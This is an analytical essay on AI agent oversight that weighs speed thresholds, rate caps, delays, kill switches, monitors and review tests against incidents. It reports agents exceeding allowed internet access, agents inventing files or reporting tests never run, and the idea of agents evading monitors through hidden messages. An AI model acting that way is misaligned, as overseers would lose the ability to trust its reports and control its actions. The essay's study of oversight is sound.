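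Rate and spending caps limit how much harm can build up before anyone notices. Suppose an office agent starts sending wrong emails at 6 pm on Friday and nobody notices until 8 am on Monday, 62 hours later. At one email a second, it would send 223,200; a cap of 20 an hour would reduce that to 1,240, still a problem but one that a few people could fix. Caps don't prevent a single disastrous action, such as deleting a database. A company with 50 agents needs a cap on their combined activity as well as on each one.

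According to Geopolitechs, many American experts worry that AI agents will find ways around limits on their resources, while many Chinese experts think quotas, credit ceilings, restricted permissions and shutdown mechanisms can contain agents. The July incident supports the American worry to some extent, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet in ways the company had not allowed. But OpenAI had some of its usual safeguards switched off at the time, so the incident is weaker evidence about limits that a company enforces fully.

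### Delays and undo

Delaying an agent's command gives a person time to cancel it, as Railway's 48-hour wait before deletion does. A delay can also reduce the number of approvals needed. An email held for an hour can be cancelled during that hour, so it doesn't need approval just because it can't be recalled once sent.

Delays add up when one action depends on another. If an agent has to send four emails in sequence and each is held for an hour, the task takes at least four hours. An action queued at 5:30 pm should probably wait until the next morning, when someone is there to object.

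Undo restores an earlier version after an action has taken effect. Where it is available, it is better than a delay because it doesn't slow the agent down when the agent is right. But other people and systems may already have acted on a mistake before it is undone. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents a stock figure, which leads to wrong orders further along the supply chain. If the agent records 40 boxes instead of 400, someone can correct the number in a moment, but the company may already have ordered 360 boxes it doesn't need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists this as a separate kind of failure, in which restoring the system doesn't reverse the outside consequences.

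### Kill switches

A kill switch shortens the stopping time in the formula for harm. Article 14 requires a similar control for high-risk systems, so that a person can bring them to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters for agents because an agent may be stopped partway through a task. If it is stopped after cancelling a customer's old booking but before making the new one, the customer has neither. Someone therefore needs a list of unfinished work and a way to complete it.

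The switch must work even if the agent does not cooperate, unlike Yue's messages telling her agent to stop. Withdrawing the agent's passwords and access tokens is more reliable, provided the company knows about all of them and about any other agents that the agent has started. IMDA recommends a central register of agents and their permissions, which would make both much easier to track.

People may also hesitate to use the kill switch. IMDA warns that as agents take over routine work, staff may forget how to do it by hand. A manager who suspects a fault in the invoicing agent will be slower to stop it if no one on staff can send invoices. Practising the manual process occasionally would therefore make the kill switch more useful, as well as keeping up reviewers' skills.

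A company can switch off only its own agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three kinds of system: those that one organisation controls, those that several organisations share under common rules, and open networks where no one is in charge. If a retailer's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent start sending each other mistaken orders, either company can end the exchange by stopping its own agent. On an open network with hundreds of companies, stopping one agent may make no difference.

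### Automated monitors and the problem of regress

Unlike people, automated monitors can follow every action as it happens. IMDA describes three types. Some raise an alarm at a fixed threshold, such as a set number of attempts to open a forbidden file. Others use statistics to find unusual patterns. The most flexible are AI agents that monitor other agents.

Monitors can also prompt an agent to check itself. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a system in which an agent reviews its results before reporting to the user if it has made ten tool calls or worked for five minutes, excluding time spent waiting. Companies can change both numbers. The time limit is a measure of how much work has built up without a check rather than of the agent's speed, since slow and fast agents both reach five minutes.

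Using AI to monitor AI leads to a regress, because people need a reason to trust the monitor too, and a further monitor would raise the same question. Adding monitors also helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous actions get past both. If they run on the same model and tend to miss the same actions, the figure could stay close to 10%.

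Turan's risk scorer, one such monitor, was far from able to replace people. On the 125 difficult actions, it could catch every dangerous one only by flagging nearly all the safe ones too. A stronger model did slightly better. Ordinary office work would be easier to sort, but an attacker would choose difficult cases on purpose.

An agent may also hide its failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that couldn't complete a task invented files or gave unsupported results. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that agents might evade monitoring by sending each other hidden messages, and that some current oversight methods rely on features that future models may not have.

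The regress of monitors checking monitors can end, because some checks need no judgement. A spending cap adds up payments and blocks any that would exceed the limit, regardless of the agent's or monitor's output. Engineers can test such a check thoroughly and then leave it alone. People can test the more flexible monitors by planting known errors and reviewing a random sample of the actions those monitors allow. These tests measure how often a monitor misses the kinds of mistakes people have thought of, but they don't prove that it is sound. That limitation is a good reason to require human approval as well for actions that would be disastrous and irreversible.

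### Logs for later review

Logs let people reconstruct what an agent did, but they can't stop it from acting. IMDA recommends prioritizing the logging of high-risk activities and making sure that nobody can delete the record of a failure.

Logs were useful in a trial by Google and Singapore's government, in which an agent filled in applications for social assistance. The agent often included personal details that the application didn't need. The testers read its recorded reasoning and found that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes treated everything it was given as required. They could then write more specific instructions.

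An agent's recorded reasoning is not a reliable account of why it acted, as IMDA notes. The record of its commands is better evidence of what happened. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's summary with that record, which would reveal, for example, that an agent had reported a successful test it never ran. Reviewers may need software to read a long log, as they did with Hugging Face's, and they then depend on the software's summary.

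### An office agent with 600 actions a day

Suppose an agent handles a small company's email, files, calendar and payments, and takes 600 actions in an eight-hour day. At first, one employee has to approve every action. If a proper review takes two minutes on average, each day's actions require 20 hours of review, so the review load is 2.5.

The company then sorts the actions by stakes and reversibility.

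| Treatment | Examples | Actions a day | What the reviewer does | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run freely | Searching files, drafting documents, moving internal meetings | 500 | Checks a random 20 afterwards, at two minutes each | 40 minutes |
| Wait an hour | Routine emails to customers, small changes to customer records | 80 | Reads a list every hour, at 15 seconds per action | 20 minutes |
| Need consent | Payments to new recipients, contracts, permanent deletions | 20 | Reviews each one beforehand, for five minutes | 100 minutes |

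The total review time falls from 20 hours to 2 hours and 40 minutes, and the review load falls to 0.33, even though the agent acts as fast as before. Reviewers now spend five minutes on each of the 20 most serious actions, which were previously part of a queue too long to clear.

The new system depends on correct sorting. If 1% of the 500 actions that run freely each day should have needed consent, five a day go ahead without it. A random check of 20 actions has about an 18% chance of including at least one of those five each day, and about a 64% chance over five working days. Reviewers will therefore probably find a sorting mistake within a week or two, but the check won't prevent the first harmful action. The software that carries out the commands, rather than the agent, should do the sorting, because an agent that misunderstands an action may put it in the wrong group.

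Dayos, a business software company whose IT support agent features in IMDA's framework, uses a similar system. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem, but an engineer has to approve the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A reviewer checks a selection of the fully automated cases every two weeks.

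The Dayos case shows that a company can sort actions this way in practice, though the framework gives no error rates. The company treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible, which is questionable. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can reset it again, but the impostor will still know whatever he read in the meantime, and with a check every two weeks he might have plenty of time to read.

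### Do approval gates destroy the value of agents?

The usual objection to approval gates is that waiting for approval wastes the time people use agents to save. *Agent-Native Applications* accepts that too much oversight reduces the benefit of delegating work, and IMDA calls continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale. Suppose an agent needs approval for each of 20 ten-second steps, and a person takes five minutes to respond to each request. The agent works for just over three minutes and waits for 100 minutes, so the person may gain little by delegating the task.

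This argument is much stronger against a gate at every step than against gates in general. In the office example, 580 of the 600 actions need no consent, because the company decided in advance what the agent may do. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, made a similar change because constant approval requests from coding agents were tiring its developers. It let them run the agents in a sandbox, an enclosed environment in which some commands can do little damage and need no approval. GovTech had begun in October 2025 with its own staff and low-risk systems, and it allowed wider use only after building further controls.

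Limits set in advance may also block good solutions along with bad ones, and people value agents partly because they find solutions nobody planned. An agent that reaches a limit can ask for an exception, and a person then has to approve only that case. Managers can also learn from these requests where the limits are too tight. If an agent asks 40 times a week to pay the same supplier $20 more than its limit allows, a manager can take ten minutes to check the supplier and raise the limit.

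## Does speed track risk? The cases compared

The table below compares the main cases. Under "what limited review", *reaction time* means there was too little time to respond, *volume* means there were too many decisions to check, and *detection* means nobody recognised the problem in time.

| Case | What the rule measures | What speed does to the rule | Can anyone undo the harm? | What limited review | What restored it, or could |
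|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition (EU) | Delay between filming and matching | Tightens it | Partly | Reaction time | Approval before the search |
| Recorded facial recognition (EU) | The same delay | Loosens it | Partly | Volume and careless checking | Other evidence, such as where the suspect was |
| Trading halts (US) | Size of a price move, sometimes within a set time | Tightens it for sudden moves | Partly | Reaction time | A pause for everyone |
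| High-frequency trading firms (EU) | Equipment and number of messages | Tightens it | Rarely | Reaction time | Automatic limits set beforehand |
| Urgent medical software (US) | Time the clinician has | Urgency tightens it | Often not | Reaction time | Testing before sale |
| Air defence (US) | Whether an attack is time-critical or overwhelming | Loosens it | No | Reaction time, volume and poor information | Better identification and training |
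| Handing control to a driver (UN) | Time the driver gets | Guarantees the driver a minimum | Often not | Reaction time | Ten seconds, then an automatic stop |
| Emergency braking (US) | Whether the car avoids collisions in tests | Requires a fast machine | A crash, often not | Reaction time | Tests beforehand |
| Insurance denials (US states) | Who decides, and how | Nothing | Yes, by paying | Volume | Appeals, for the few who made them |
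| PocketOS deletion | No legal rule on speed | Nothing | Only the provider could | Reaction time | A 48-hour delay, added later |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | No legal rule on speed | Nothing | Not for copied data | Detection | Two companies comparing records |

Reaction time limited human review in eight of the eleven cases, but legal rules respond to this limit differently. Four become stricter, one becomes looser, one gives the person more time, and one requires a faster machine. No legal rule on speed covered the eighth case, the PocketOS deletion.

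This comparison includes only cases that lawmakers wrote rules for or in which something went wrong. It can therefore show whether speed caused the harm in a particular case, but not how often fast systems fail.

### Slowing each system down

One way to test whether speed tracks risk is to imagine each machine running at a tenth of its speed, with everything else unchanged. Knight Capital would have lost far less in the same 45 minutes, about $46 million if losses grew at a constant rate, or under $5 million if they grew with the square of its position.

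An emergency brake would be almost useless if its computer took two seconds to react instead of a fifth of a second. A car at 62 mph would travel 55 metres before the brakes began to work, and a human driver would usually brake sooner.

Several of the other cases would have barely changed if the systems had been slower. PocketOS would have lost its database in 90 seconds instead of nine. Cigna's doctors would have had the same denials to sign. Someone whom police wrongly identified from week-old footage would still have faced arrest, only a little later.

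Slow systems can also fail when reviewers face no deadline. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine for about a month. The agent repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes for less than they cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and lost money. The sums were trivial, and anyone could have compared the prices with the costs at any time that month.

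### When speed adds risk

Speed adds risk when nobody can undo the result, because people can then help only by stepping in before it happens. The system's speed matters only relative to how quickly someone is likely to respond, so the risk rises in steps. In the PocketOS case, taking 90 seconds would have been as bad as taking nine, and only a delay of hours would have helped.

Speed also adds risk when a system repeats one error. Palmer (2026), in *The red flag for AI?*, calls this the distinctive risk of AI. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a 1% chance of misreading a new rule. On average, ten will get it wrong. If they all use one program that has a 1% chance of misreading it, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that every clinic gets it right and a 1% chance that all 1,000 get it wrong. If the program is wrong, a faster one reaches more patients before anyone notices.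 Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that institutions that rely on the same models may fail together. But a single correction can fix a shared error everywhere.

The third condition is that systems react to each other. Suppose each automatic sale in a falling market sets off an average of 1.2 more. If trading programs take ten seconds to react, the chain goes through six rounds in a minute and the number of sales per round triples. If they take one second, it goes through 60 rounds and the number grows about 56,000-fold, though a real market would run out of buyers long before that. But if each sale sets off an average of only 0.8 more, the chain dies out at any speed, and sooner with faster programs. Speed is therefore most dangerous when each sale sets off more than one other on average. A trading halt can help by giving buyers time to enter the market, so that each sale sets off fewer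 others.

### The case for a speed threshold

Legal scholars distinguish precise rules from broad standards. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, defines a rule as a fixed legal result that follows from particular facts. His example is a speed limit of 65 mph. A driver doing 80 has broken it even if he is driving carefully on an empty road. A standard would require him to drive at a reasonable speed, and a court would decide later whether his speed was reasonable.

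A speed threshold for automated systems would have the same advantages. An inspector could check it from timestamps. Developers would know while designing a product whether the rule covered it, as trading firms wanted when ESMA reconsidered its definition of high-frequency trading. Nobody would have to establish the company's intent, and the regulator could act before any harm occurred.

A speed-based rule would also be cheap to enforce. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that governing agents well takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments currently struggle to provide. A regulator with six staff could enforce a rule about timestamps, but would have trouble judging the quality of review at several hundred companies.

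### The case against

The first problem is that operators can evade a speed threshold by adding a short delay. Under the EU's AI Act, minor delays don't count, but a court may then have to ask why police added one, which is the kind of question about intent that a speed threshold was supposed to avoid.

Speed thresholds also become outdated. Palmer's title refers to Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required someone to walk 60 yards ahead of a self-propelled vehicle with a red flag and limited these vehicles to 2 mph in towns. Parliament exempted light vehicles in 1896, by which time cars had appeared. A limit of two messages a second for trading software may come to look just as outdated. Thresholds based on human reaction time should last longer, because drivers in 2040 will probably need about as long to look up and take the wheel as drivers do now.

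A speed threshold low enough to cover dangerous systems would also cover many harmless ones. Spam filters, card fraud checks and most other software act in well under a second.

Delay can also help an attacker. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites a case in which intruders using AI moved from one computer to another inside a network in 27 seconds. If a person needed a minute to approve each defensive block, the intruders could make that move twice before the first approval. The 27-second figure comes from a company that sells security products, but it's hard to see how a person could reliably step in within that time. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose software that would allow, change or block an AI system's actions, usually within a tenth of a second, and pass only ambiguous cases to a person. They have not tested the design.

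Finally, a speed threshold does not account for volume or detection. It would hardly address the cases of doctors with thousands of denials to sign, or of staff who saw several warnings and did not connect them.

### Choosing between a rule and a standard

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains the choice between the two partly by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write but less to apply, which makes it more attractive when the same situation comes up often.

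Suppose a precise rule costs $2 million more to develop than a standard but saves $500 in legal advice and argument each time someone has to apply it. The rule pays for itself after 4,000 uses. That would take 400 years for an event that happens ten times a year, but about a week for an agent that takes 600 actions a day, if each action needed a separate legal judgment. This favours precise rules for routine actions and a standard for rare or unusual ones.

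Kaplow also discusses the main weakness of rules, which is that they cover some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct. A speed threshold does both, since it covers the spam filter and misses the vending machine.

Laws and guidance that refer to speed often don't give a number. The AI Act refers to a "significant delay", and neither the US directive on autonomous weapons nor the FDA's guidance defines "time-critical". These terms are standards, which are harder to evade than a number but lack much of the certainty that makes speed attractive as a trigger. The clearest numbers are in rules about how long people have to respond, such as the ten seconds a driver gets to take over.

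### Three possible triggers

A legislator who wants extra safeguards for some automated systems could choose among at least three triggers:

- *A speed threshold.* The safeguards apply if, for example, an action takes effect within a minute of the system receiving its input.
- *Irreversibility.* They apply if a mistake could do serious harm that nobody can undo.
- *A review test.* They apply if competent review cannot finish before serious harm becomes irreversible.

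The review test compares two periods, both counted from when someone could first learn of the action. A system passes if:

Time to notice + time in the queue + time to review + time to stop or reverse < review window

Suppose a bank can recall a mistaken transfer for 48 hours. Staff usually notice a mistake after 20 hours, the case waits 10 hours for a reviewer, and the review and the recall take an hour each. The total is 32 hours, so the system passes. If nobody checks the accounts over a weekend and staff take 60 hours to notice the mistake, the system fails.

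The next table applies the three triggers to the same cases. "Yes" means that the extra safeguards would apply.

| Case | Speed threshold | Irreversibility | Review test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | Yes | Yes, for a wrongful arrest | Often |
| Search of week-old footage | No, counting from the recording | Yes, for a wrongful arrest | No, if police check before arresting anyone |
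| Knight's trading software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heart tool for the next 24 hours | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Heart tool for long-term risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Air defence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency braking | Yes | Rarely, for needless braking | Yes |
| Insurance denials | Probably not | Usually not | Only if the queue gets too long |
| PocketOS deletion | Yes | Yes | Yes without the 48-hour delay, no with it |
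| OpenAI's agents | Yes | Yes | Yes, given how long staff took to connect the warnings |

The two heart tools show the difference best. Bad advice from either could lead to permanent harm, and only the review test separates them.

Irreversibility works well as a test for the worst cases but covers too many others. A wrong answer from almost any medical or engineering program could lead to permanent harm if everyone accepted it. Adding the word "serious" excludes some of these cases but leads to arguments about what counts as serious.

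If the review test considered only time, it would pass a system that denies insurance claims, because there is plenty of time to correct the denials, even though doctors may sign them without reading. The word "competent" in the test has to rule out such sign-offs. The test also misses the harm caused by the act of searching old footage, since checking the matches carefully afterwards doesn't restore anyone's anonymity.

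All three triggers can be used to identify a problem but not to choose the remedy. For emergency braking, for example, the safeguard has to be testing beforehand, not approval or a delay.

The review test seems to fit the cases best, but it is the hardest to apply. A speed threshold could still help as a first filter. A company whose system acts within a minute might have to explain how anyone would catch a mistake, and the regulator could accept a good explanation. Slow systems that make many decisions would need a separate filter based on volume.

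### What a regulator would have to measure

To apply a speed threshold, the regulator has to decide when the clock starts and when an action takes effect. A search of week-old footage takes a week if the clock starts at the recording, but perhaps five seconds if it starts when an officer submits the picture. A scheduled deletion might take effect when the system accepts the command or when the data disappear, 48 hours later.

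A company's own description is not enough to establish whether an action can be reversed. Railway told one customer that a deletion was permanent and later recovered another customer's data after the same kind of command. A regulator could ask for drills in which staff delete test data and record how much they recover, how long it takes and what it costs. Drills work less well when other people have already acted on the mistake, because a company can't practise undoing, for example, a competitor's use of a leaked price list.

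The review test needs the most information:

- how long staff take to notice planted errors, including at night and at weekends;
- how long cases wait at the busiest times;
- how many errors reviewers catch when they have the usual amount of time;
- how long it takes to stop the system or reverse an action;
- how soon serious harm becomes permanent.

The regulator would need to look at the slow cases, because average review times would hide too much. If review takes 30 minutes on average but three hours in one case out of ten, and harm becomes permanent after an hour, then one mistake in ten does permanent harm even if the reviewers are perfect.

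Agents add a further difficulty because their tasks vary. *Regulating AI Agents* criticises the AI Act for assuming that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, and argues that occasional checks leave regulators badly equipped to oversee agents. An agent might pass the review test while it drafts letters but fail once someone connects it to the company's bank account. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it gave the agent a new power.

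### Scholars who doubt human review

All of this assumes that people can catch mistakes if they have enough time. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. People are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to use faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them.

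Green's examples include a wrongful arrest in Detroit and police in London who misjudged live face matches. The Detroit match came from stored images, so human checking failed at both speeds. He also said that people overseeing systems such as Gmail's spam protection have many cases and little time, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Lawmakers still rely heavily on human review, and Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that it is becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI.

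Green wants institutions to do more of the oversight. Before using an algorithm for a decision, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the agency's case.

This is a serious objection to a review test based only on timing. It is weaker if the company has to prove that its reviewers catch errors, which is roughly what Green asks of governments. His evidence also comes mostly from officials who had to judge whether a prediction about a person was right. An engineer deciding whether to delete a database that customers are using probably has an easier question to answer, if the request makes clear what the command will do.

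In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) are less opposed to human review, but they think lawmakers use it carelessly. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker who falls into it combines fast machines with flexible people and expects to get both advantages. The result can instead combine their weaknesses, if the person slows the machine down but still has no time to think.

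One of their examples is the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain distrusted the ship's glitch-prone navigation system and used it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards, and crew members then transferred control of the steering without realising it. More human control had made the ship less safe, and the speed of the software had little to do with the collision.

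Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for involving a person, such as correcting errors, giving reasons, respecting the dignity of the people affected, taking responsibility, and slowing things down. These reasons call for different timing. Someone correcting an error has to act before the harm becomes permanent, while someone explaining a refused loan can do it the next day. A rule that only requires a human to be involved doesn't specify when that person must act.

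They also criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act for making nobody responsible for the person and machine as a combined system. The draft required companies that built high-risk AI to make oversight possible, but it didn't require organisations that used the AI to train the overseer. The final Act partly fixed this by requiring those organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

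### Deliberate friction

Some scholars want to slow systems down. *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (Frischmann and Benesch, 2023) proposes measures such as a delay before a social media post appears, or a question that checks whether users understand what they are agreeing to share. *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) also argues for slowing users down on social media, because platforms often sacrifice reflection and trust for engagement and advertising revenue.

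Frischmann and Benesch compare these measures with permit requirements for marches and bans on megaphones at night. US courts tend to accept such laws more readily than laws about what people may say, as long as they apply regardless of content. They also stress that friction is a means and has no value in itself.

Their main examples slow down the person making the decision, who might use the time to reconsider. Slowing an AI agent, by contrast, helps only if somebody else looks at what it is about to do. A question that tests the reviewer's understanding may work better here than a timer. Before an engineer approves a deletion, for instance, the system could ask which customers use the data. An engineer who can't answer would learn that they don't know whom the deletion affects, which they might not realize while waiting 30 seconds for a button to appear.

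Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could reduce the risks of high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade. This would slow trading and might satisfy a regulator who wanted to end the practice. But it would be a poor way to catch mistakes, since Knight's orders looked normal one at a time. An exchange can also slow trading without human approval, by routing orders through a coil of cable.

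### Correcting errors afterwards

Palmer, who runs national cyber defence for a small island state, thinks it disproportionate for a person to check every AI decision before it takes effect. He would apply review to the oversight system as a whole, with testing before release, live monitoring, circuit breakers and a quick way for people to contest a decision. A different AI model could also do some of the checking. For a small class of decisions that seriously affect someone, he thinks a person should still hear the case and be able to change the outcome.

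The Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, takes nearly the opposite view. In a 2025 resolution that Palmer quotes, it considers human oversight unlikely to be meaningful if people can get help only after a decision has affected them. Green adds that review after the fact is slow and puts the burden on people the system has already harmed. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention without guidance on how to judge the quality of a later review.

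Palmer's approach works well for errors such as a wrong product recommendation or a misfiled invoice. It is much weaker if the organisation waits for complaints, because people often don't complain. Few people appeal insurance denials, for example. The organisation should therefore look for errors itself.

It also has to correct them quickly, because reversible harm can become permanent. An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay $350 for a blood test can usually correct the mistake six months later by refunding the money with interest. If a government wrongly stops a family's benefits of $350 a week, it can also repay the money after six months, but by then the family may have lost its home.
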